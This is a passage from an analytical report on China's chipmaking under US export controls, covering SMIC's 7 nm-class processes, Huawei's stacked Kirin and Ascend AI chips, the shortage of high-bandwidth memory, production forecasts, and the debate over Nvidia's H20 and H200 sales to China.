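Six months later Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. N+3 was slightly denser, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million. Its lowest wires were also packed more tightly than those Intel currently ships on its far more advanced 18A process, though these wires are only one part of a process. SMIC reached this density with several layout tricks, such as placing a transistor's electrical contact directly above its working area instead of beside it, which reduces the height of each row of transistors.

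Despite its density, Huawei's Kirin 9030 is not a competitive phone chip. It performs about as well as the chips in leading Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's small, low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's largest core while drawing 1 watt to the Huawei core's 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs, but much of it comes from the process, because a modern process lets a designer run more transistors at a lower voltage.

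Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could go further without EUV. They sketch a hypothetical N+4 with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020, and an N+5 with 163.6 million. Each step gets harder because the wiring has to be finer. N+4 would need a pitch of about 35 nm in the third wiring layer. With double patterning, the scanner would have to print a 70 nm pitch, just below the 72 nm limit, so this layer would need quadruple patterning too.

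### Cost and volume

If the report on SemiWiki is right, SMIC's 5 nm-class wafers cost about 50% more than TSMC's. SMIC could not survive that in an open market, but its customers cannot buy from TSMC. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only foundry making 7 nm-class chips, and reports that its fabs, most of which make older chips, ran at 93.7% of capacity. Its net profit had nearly tripled in a year. By the third quarter, 90.8% of its revenue came from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). The American controls have given SMIC buyers who will pay more for worse chips, and critics of the October 2022 rule predicted this substitution.

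Low yields still hurt SMIC because defective chips take up time on scarce machines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's 7nm capacity is a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

Raimondo's doubts about scale proved wrong for phones. In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported. If all the chips were as small as the Kirin 9000s and half of them worked, that would have taken about 330,000 wafers, or roughly 9,000 a month. The newer Kirins are larger, so the real total is probably higher. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, puts China's total output of such chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably a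 month, so phones alone may have taken close to half of it. The 15% yield is implausible as an average for the period, since Huawei would have needed about 29,000 wafers a month.

Beijing wants much higher output. Nikkei's sources said the targets were 100,000 wafers within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030, but that controls on machines made it uncertain whether China could reach them. According to TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that three plants for Huawei's AI chips could together surpass SMIC's capacity. Ahmad and Wagner say the government has told SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong, so restrictions aimed at SMIC alone will matter less.

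### LogicFolding

Huawei has also responded to the EUV ban by stacking transistors instead of shrinking them. In May 2026 its chip chief, He Tingbo, presented LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, so that a signal can cross to the other die instead of travelling along a long wire. Shorter wires carry signals faster and with less energy, so the chip can run at a lower voltage.

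The first product to use Huawei's LogicFolding architecture was the Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September. About 50 million copper connections, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, join its dies, according to Huawei's paper. TSMC's roadmap for a similar technology gave a spacing of 6 micrometres for 2025. Huawei says the chip's AI unit uses up to 66% less power than before for the same performance, its graphics unit 58% less and its largest processor core 41% less. Li (2026) reports a claimed 55% rise in transistor density without a new process, in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. Huawei's launch figures were 155 million transistors per square millimetre before and 238 million after, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* in Tom's Hardware.

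Two independent teardowns help explain that number. Geekerwan, a Chinese review channel, had a laboratory slice the chip open, and a researcher who publishes as Kurnal photographed both dies. Each die measures about 120 square millimetres, so the chip contains 70% more silicon than its predecessor, whose single die measured a little over 140. The upper die does most of the calculating, while the lower one holds mostly cache, the chip's fast on-board memory, and connections to the rest of the phone. The design therefore looks more like an elaborate version of AMD's 3D V-Cache, which stacks extra memory on a processor, than like folded logic. Bùi makes the same comparison in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*.

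Ahmad and Wagner had already pointed out that the density figures in Huawei's roadmap are the number of transistors in all layers divided by the area of only one. If the launch figures are whole-chip averages calculated this way, the new chip has about 29 billion transistors and the old one about 22 billion. Huawei would then have used 70% more silicon to get a third more transistors, and density per square millimetre of silicon would have fallen from 155 million to about 119 million. Other companies can also stack chips, and Huawei's method would give AMD's MI450X, an AI chip due in 2026, 460 million transistors per square millimetre, far above Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

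Stacking two dies helps in a phone, which has little room and a small battery, but it uses more of China's scarce wafers per chip. Its effect on yield depends on testing. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 79% of the dies work. If Huawei bonds them untested, both dies will work in only 62% of pairs, no better than the yield of a single die twice the size. If it tests them first and bonds only the working ones, the only further losses come from bonding. The Russian site iXBT's *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026) notes that Huawei reportedly puts the stacked Kirin chip only in its most expensive flagship phones, which may point to production problems. Huawei says the chip is already in mass production, and it plans to use the stacking method, LogicFolding, in an AI chip around 2030.

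### What became of the 7 nm prediction

After six years, Khan and Flynn's prediction that Chinese fabs would get no further than 7 nm without EUV machines is close to right. N+3 is denser than TSMC's original 7 nm process, but it is still derived from 7 nm technology and falls well short of 5 nm. TSMC was mass-producing 5 nm chips in the year Khan and Flynn published, and has since advanced two more generations. A working N+4 would prove the prediction wrong, and physics doesn't rule one out if Ahmad and Wagner's sketch is sound.

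The 7 nm ceiling has been less of a handicap than the prediction implied. Huawei has recovered its phone business, and its AI chips are made with the same family of processes. The Hudson Institute nevertheless saw the Mate 60 Pro as proof that the controls work, because SMIC's yields were so poor. Poor yields are evidence that the controls limit how many chips China can make, and the current shortage of 7 nm capacity suggests that they still do. But poor yields do not show that Chinese companies must keep buying foreign chips, since Huawei now uses its own in its phones at whatever price SMIC charges. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) quotes the Chinese economist Liu Gang as saying that manufacturing is still a key area where China lags behind, despite its progress in design.

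SMIC bought its immersion scanners legally, along with most of its other machines. Khan and Flynn's main proposal would have denied it those scanners too, so SMIC's success is not a fair test of that proposal. In 2023 industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm fab needs. Huawei advertises the Kirin 9050 Pro as free of American technology, but TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* points out that making it still relies on ASML scanners and on Applied Materials and Lam Research machines from before October 2022. For phone processors, China now depends on the companies that made SMIC's machines instead of on TSMC, and those machines will eventually need foreign parts or Chinese substitutes.

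## Huawei's Ascend AI chips and the shortage of memory

An AI chip is harder to replace than a phone processor. It needs several times as much working silicon, as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese firms had barely begun to make when the United States restricted foreign supplies in December 2024. Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, so the number and quality of its Ascend chips are a good measure of how far China can do without Nvidia.

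### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

Huawei said little in public about its planned AI chips until September 2025, when Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, gave their speeds and launch dates up to 2028 in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The table gives calculation speed as total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls.

| Chip | First available | Calculation speed (TPP) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
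|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 8 or more |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 140,000 | 22 |

On paper, the 910C has about four fifths of the H100's calculation speed and almost the same memory speed. But researchers at DeepSeek concluded that it delivers only 60% of the H100's performance, as McGuire (2025) notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

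The 950 is slower than the 910C, which it replaces. McGuire took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make good AI chips in volume, and that TSMC might have made nearly all the earlier ones. Epoch AI also traces the drop to SMIC but sees it as a sensible trade of speed per chip for more chips. The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 uses two of about 400. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about 64 good ones instead of 21. Each 950 is about a third slower than a 910C, but Huawei would get three times as many chips from a wafer, and so nearly twice the computing power.

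The two versions of the 950 use the same dies but different memory. Xu described the 950PR's memory as low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the ordinary memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the dies to be HBM. Slow memory matters little in prefill, when the chip processes a user's prompt, so Huawei sells the 950PR for that and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for generating answers and training models. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of a B300. At that price, it would match the B300 in memory speed per dollar but cost 3.4 times as much per calculation.

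Huawei has since moved up the launch of its next generation. Xu had promised the 960 for the end of 2027, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT is due in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third. The 960 would match the H100's calculation speed more than four years after Nvidia launched the H100. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, based on a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin with the 950. If the 960DT arrives on time with double the 950's speed, the ratio will be closer to nine, which is still higher than the current ratio of just under seven between Nvidia's B300 and the 950.

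### Joining thousands of weaker chips

Xu conceded that mainland China will lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips. Any CloudMatrix chip can send data to any other at 400 gigabytes a second, less than half the speed inside Nvidia's Blackwell rack. According to Xu, copper cables can connect at most two racks, so Huawei uses optical cables between racks. These reach much further but have been less reliable, and their modules use power to convert electrical signals to light and back.

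Systems with many chips suit mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and send each token to only a few of them. With more chips, each one holds fewer sub-networks and reads less from its own memory. But the chips must exchange more messages, and badly written software can leave them waiting for one another.

Xu gave no power figures for individual Ascend chips. But the CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's GB200 system and calculates about 1.7 times as fast, so it draws roughly four times as much power, or 550 to 600 kilowatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $400,000 a year, some $240,000 more than running the same calculations on Nvidia hardware would cost. If the 384 chips cost $20,000 each, or nearly $8 million in total, the extra electricity adds about 3% of the purchase price each year, which a Chinese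 company that cannot get enough chips will accept.

Customers had installed more than 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend super-node systems by September 2026, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each system holds 384 chips, together they draw over half a gigawatt from the grid, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

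Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system. But it uses 114 times as many chips, so each Huawei chip provides about a seventeenth as much computing power as each Nvidia chip. Huawei also cannot connect that many chips at full speed. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system, and data moving between pods shares links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows large jobs.

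Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, enough for 39 full SuperPoDs, so few customers will get one soon.

### Dies from TSMC, memory from Samsung

Huawei could sell hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2025 largely because it had obtained the parts abroad. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through Sophgo in 2024, despite the October 2022 rule. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI calls a shell company, has denied doing business with Huawei. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million 910C chips, in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

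An intermediary that designs its own chips is a much more plausible customer for a fab than the brokers who supply the Chinese military. TSMC does not seem to have discovered who the real customer was until it had delivered millions of dies.

Huawei's suppliers built up the memory more openly. The HBM controls of 2 December 2024 gave sellers until 31 December to comply fully. Samsung had won little business from Western AI chip companies and had memory to sell. Patel and colleagues estimate that it sent China 11.4 million stacks in total, 7 million of them in December. Other suppliers brought the stockpile to about 13 million. Some HBM kept arriving after the deadline. Patel and colleagues say two Asian companies supplied it attached to chips that did not work, so that it counted as part of a finished product.

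A teardown of a 910C, the leading Ascend chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 910C's success that year was therefore weak evidence that China could make such a chip by itself.

### The scarcest input sets the output

A 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM. Ignoring packaging failures, the number of chips that Huawei can finish from *D* working dies and *M* stacks is:

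Chips = the smaller of *D* ÷ 2 and *M* ÷ 8

Suppose that Huawei has 2 million dies and 2 million stacks of memory. The dies are enough for a million chips, but the memory is enough for only 250,000, so Huawei finishes 250,000 chips and has 1.5 million dies left over. It could double its output by doubling its supply of memory, but more dies would not help.

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. They concluded that Huawei could make only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips from Chinese memory that year. With enough memory for all its dies, Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

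The same arithmetic gives the size of Huawei's leftover stockpile:

1. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. One package in five fails and wastes its memory, so Huawei used up about 7.6 million stacks.
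4. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more of the 910C after further packaging failures.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because HBM smuggled in 2025 left some of the stockpile unused. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it inferred the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Huawei's 2026 designs make the memory go further. The smaller version of the 950DT needs four stacks instead of eight, though they have to be newer and larger ones, and the 950PR probably needs none. Epoch AI divides the year's expected output by the source of the memory:

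| Chip | Source of its memory | Expected output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that still looks right for chips that contain HBM. They had dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use, but Huawei got around the limit by selling a chip with ordinary memory for the one stage of the work where it is good enough.

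That choice means the supply of dies may again limit production. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) names SMIC as the limit on 950PR production and predicts that the 750,000 chips Huawei plans to make will fall short of orders. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and thought Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 of them. Nikkei's sources, however, put China's total output of such wafers below 20,000 a month.

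Whether SMIC can make enough dies for Huawei's 950 chips depends on yield. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, all the 950s in the table would need about 2,800 wafers a month, which SMIC could easily spare. At 0.65, using the formula that allows for clustered defects, they would need about 8,100. Huawei's phones already use at least 9,000 a month, so if Nikkei's figure is right and yields are that poor, SMIC's lines are nearly full before counting any wafers for Cambricon or Alibaba. Memory clearly limits the 950DT, while dies may well limit the 950PR.

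Beijing apparently saw memory as the tighter constraint. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

### CXMT's attempt to make HBM

To make HBM, a manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each memory die, fills them with metal, grinds the wafers thin and bonds a stack of dies together. CXMT made ordinary memory in large volumes, only a couple of years behind the leaders, but it lacked the equipment to convert its lines to HBM. In 2024 it stockpiled years' worth of tools because it expected to be added to the Entity List. As of September 2025 it had not been added, and it could still buy equipment for making the holes from Japan. American controls cover some of the best bonding machines, but older machines do the same job more slowly. Chinese packaging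 companies such as JCET and Tongfu can also do the stacking, so restricting CXMT alone would leave China another way to stack HBM.

SemiAnalysis expects the capacity that CXMT devotes to HBM to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses those figures to forecast what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei would produce about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia. By 2028, Nvidia would have only 11 times as much HBM, but its newer chips would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much as Nvidia.

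By 2028, more memory would help Huawei less than it does now, because slow chips would also hold it back. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as China supplied that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Why the estimates differ

The forecasts count different mixes of chips, so the table converts McGuire's and SemiAnalysis's to H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's rates, about 0.79 for a 910C and 0.51 for a 950. McGuire's shares are his own, while SemiAnalysis's are calculated from Epoch AI's figure of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia.

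| Forecast for 2026 | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 650,000 | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4% |
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | About 1% |
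| SemiAnalysis, no shortage of memory | Over 5 million | 4 million | About 17% |

The forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about memory. McGuire starts from the highest public estimates of Huawei's production, assumes growth, and doubles everything for his high case, without modeling memory. Epoch AI adds up each source of memory, including the stockpile and smuggling. SemiAnalysis excludes both from its low figure because it expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Its low forecast for finished chips is therefore consistent with its finding that SMIC can make plenty of dies, and the gap between its two rows is a rough estimate of how much production China loses to the HBM shortage.

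Actual shipments were close to the higher estimates. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while McGuire's median case assumed 400,000 from Huawei and SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000. The research firm IDC later counted 812,000 Ascend chips shipped in China, according to *Huawei потеснила Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-процессоров* (Многословный, 2026). McGuire had described his high case as extremely generous to Huawei, but it was about right for 2025. His conclusion still holds because even that case gave Huawei only 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

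All the shares in the table compare computing power. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Memory bandwidth is the better measure for companies that mainly use the chips to answer users' questions.

### Huawei's share of the Chinese market

Huawei now rivals Nvidia in China despite making so little computing power. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market, once 95%, had shrunk to roughly 40% by 2025, level with Huawei's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Bernstein forecast that in 2026 Nvidia would have 8% and Huawei 50%. TrendForce similarly forecast a share of nearly 90% for all Chinese suppliers combined.

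Nvidia still led China's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 chips, or 34%, according to IDC figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Huawei had 572,000, or 28%, and the next four Chinese suppliers brought the domestic share to at least 47%. In September Huawei's Xu said he thought Ascend's share should be higher than Nvidia's, but Huawei gave no data, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. He could be right about the months since June, because Huawei's shipments are rising and Nvidia's fell 44% in a year.

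Analysts also measure different markets. IDC includes AI chips of every quality, so a modest Chinese chip for running trained models counts the same as an Nvidia B300. IDC did not say whether its Nvidia total included smuggled chips. TrendForce's figure covers only high-end chips and, like Bernstein's 2026 figure, is a forecast.

None of these shares measures how much of China's demand the sellers can meet. If Chinese companies want 4 million chips but can get only 2 million, 1.8 million of them domestic, Chinese makers have 90% of sales but meet 45% of demand. Washington's restrictions and Beijing's requirement that companies seek approval to import Nvidia's chips both reduce total sales, so the domestic share can rise even if Chinese makers sell no more chips.

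There is good evidence of unmet demand. Xu said in September that Huawei could not make enough AI equipment even for China and was limiting its sales abroad. The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. Huawei expects roughly $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, values the Chinese market at $50 billion. Huang has a reason to overstate the market because he is campaigning against the controls, but Huawei's expected revenue is far below even half his figure.

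The shortage creates an opportunity for the reliance strategy, because Chinese companies that cannot get enough Ascend chips have good reason to buy foreign ones. But Xu said that China could not accept others deciding whether to sell it chips and should aim for complete self-sufficiency.

China could also become less dependent on foreign chips without catching up with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese HBM capacity grows 18-fold by 2030 and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, so the American lead could still satisfy an advocate of denial. But it would be at least half of Nvidia's output in 2026, and Chinese companies with that much domestic supply might no longer need to accept a foreign seller's conditions.

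## Nvidia's H20 and H200: selling weaker chips to keep Chinese buyers

Chinese companies that cannot get enough Ascend chips have a reason to buy foreign ones, and the Trump administration twice tried to take advantage of this. It let Nvidia sell China the H20 in 2025 and the much faster H200 in 2026, but not its best chips. These sales are the closest thing to a direct test of the reliance strategy. They differed somewhat from what Khan and Flynn had proposed, because Chinese fabs could already make 7 nm chips on imported machines when the sales began.

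### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just inside the export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence for the chip, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and for parts it had promised to buy. Officials relented in late July, during a truce in the trade war. They granted licences for some Chinese customers over the next few weeks, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by 27 August, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). In return for the licences, the government wanted 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales.

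Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in one quarter if "geopolitical" issues went away. It sold about $60 million worth, 3% of the lower figure. After Washington licensed the sales, Beijing told Chinese firms to prioritize domestic chips, according to *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips* (2025) by Craig Singleton, a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank.

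### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025, after meeting Xi, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the terms. Officials now review a licence case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800, while the B300 exceeds both limits, at 54,000 and 8,000. The October 2023 test did not include memory speed.

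The exporter also has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use up foundry capacity that American customers need
- China's total purchases of that model, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what American customers have bought since it went on sale
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States
- the buyer has no military use for the chips and will screen anyone who rents them remotely
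- a cloud company will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 890,000 GPUs that IAPS thought the rule could let into China would about match Huawei's expected 2026 output in computing power. But the allowance would soon stop growing, because it depends on American purchases of an ageing chip.

Washington collects 25% through a tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The rule itself contains no charge, but it requires this route because the laboratory has to test the chips on American soil and case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. Officials would still presume denial for a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. The administration probably chose a tariff on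 arrival over another share of export revenue because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### How many chips reached China

| Period | What Washington allowed | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20, from August 2025 | Sales to some customers, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government | About $60 million |
| H200, May to July 2026 | Up to 100,000 chips for each approved company | Under $890 million, less than 1% of data-centre revenue |
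| H200 and related chips, August to October 2026 | The same | $2.4 billion, 2.2% of data-centre revenue |

The H200s that Nvidia delivered to China between May and July were the first AI chips it had sold there under licence since the H20, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】英偉達確認向華交付H200芯片，惟銷售收入佔數據中心業務不足1%* (2026). Over the previous six months, Nvidia had written off $400 million of surplus H200s. The surplus weakens one argument against the sales, which is that every chip sent to China is one that an American company cannot have.

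Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, but that ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, who was standing in for Huang during his brief resignation, announced that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* reported that she gave no reason.

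Beijing had already been keeping most H200s out. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter said in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By Epoch AI's estimate, those chips have about two thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since less than $3.3 billion of sales over two quarters would put the price under $5,500 a chip. Nvidia had presumably not yet booked most of them as sales, or else the sources' figure is too high. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, those sales would amount to at most 130,000 chips, compared with the million that Washington was prepared to license.

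### The case for selling

Advocates of selling argue that Chinese companies will spend tens of billions of dollars on AI chips whatever Washington does. If they buy Nvidia chips, their engineers learn CUDA and publish code that runs on Nvidia hardware, which makes that hardware more useful to other developers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. The United States also keeps the better chips for itself and can stop selling the weaker ones.

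If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, the same money goes to Huawei. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wanted to deny Huawei that income, and Huang has argued for years that the controls encourage Chinese rivals. He repeated this under questioning in Congress on 1 December 2026, saying that excluding Nvidia gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This is the best version of the argument, because customers also help a chipmaker improve its products. ByteDance's engineers will find faults in Huawei's software that Huawei's own staff would miss, and if they have no alternative they will wait for Huawei to fix them. Huawei could then sell the improved product in other countries.

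Advocates also say that Chinese sales pay for American research, which was a serious point in 2022 but is weak now. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion. A company with that much spare cash is not cutting research for lack of a few billion dollars from China. Nvidia also cannot meet the demand it already has. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that when Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres in November, Kress said the backlog of orders was so long that the change would not affect total revenue.

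### How CUDA creates switching costs

Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming library. PyTorch breaks the model into operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, and for each one calls a kernel, a small program tuned for one kind of chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, these kernels come largely from libraries that the company has refined for nearly two decades.

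A team that moves its model to Ascend chips uses Huawei's kernels instead of Nvidia's, and first has to find out which ones are missing or slow and write those itself. Then it has to check that the model still produces the same results, since two chips can round numbers differently and small differences can build up over a long training run. Finally, it has to work out again how thousands of chips should divide the work and exchange data, and how the system should recover when one fails.

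Newer software has taken over part of this job. PyTorch can now generate many kernels automatically. Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets an engineer write a kernel once and compile it for more than one maker's chips. vLLM, a popular free program for running trained models, has a version for Ascend. AI coding tools should help too, because it is easy to check that a translated kernel gives the same answers as the original. These tools help most with inference, which means running finished models, because it uses the same few kernels for months. Training is harder to move to another maker's chips because researchers keep inventing new operations and faults in a cluster of thousands of chips are difficult to trace.

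Switching away from CUDA also costs big buyers little relative to what they spend on chips. If it takes 50 engineers working for a year, at $300,000 each, the switch costs $15 million. That adds 30% to the cost of a $50 million cluster but only 0.3% to a $5 billion order. Universities and start-ups should therefore be much more locked in to CUDA than ByteDance or Alibaba.

According to *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), from CNAS, a think tank that opposes the sales, Anthropic began on Nvidia's GPUs and moved most of its computing to other chips, mainly Amazon's and Google's, while Google DeepMind now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. CNAS argues that if these companies could leave Nvidia without political pressure, Chinese companies whose government is urging them to leave probably can too. This is good evidence that engineers can get past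 the software barrier. But Anthropic and DeepMind moved to excellent chips that were available in quantity, while a Chinese company that moves to Ascend gets slower chips and has to wait for them.

### Whether a sale adds compute or replaces a Chinese chip

CNAS compares an AI chip to a generator. Unlike a power company, which can cut off a customer's electricity, the maker of a generator has no say in what the owner does with it once it is running. An H200 that has reached Beijing likewise keeps working if Washington stops further sales, so the seller has leverage only over future purchases. That leverage can still be large in a fast-growing industry, since a company that plans to double its compute every year needs as many new chips next year as it has now. But buyers who expect a cutoff will stockpile, and Singleton endorses a warning that sales would turn scarcity into stockpiles.

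The two sides disagree most about what a Chinese company would do without the H200. The answer depends on how many chips China can make, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 1 million chips if each cost $30,000, 2 million at $20,000 and 3 million at $10,000. Chinese chipmakers spend $10,000 to make each chip and will not sell for less. For simplicity, foreign and Chinese chips are equally good and sell at the same price.

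| Chinese capacity | Imports | Chinese chips sold | Total chips | Price | Chinese makers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | None | 1 million | 1 million | $30,000 | $20 billion |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million | $20,000 | $10 billion |
| 4 million | None | 3 million | 3 million | $10,000 | None |
| 4 million | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million | $10,000 | None |

When Chinese capacity is 4 million chips, each imported chip replaces a Chinese one and China's compute stays the same, as advocates of selling hope. When capacity is only 1 million, imports double China's compute and Chinese makers still sell everything they produce. Chinese chips would go unsold only if imports exceeded 2 million.

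China is short of chips. Huawei cannot fill its orders, and by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. The critics are therefore right about compute for now.

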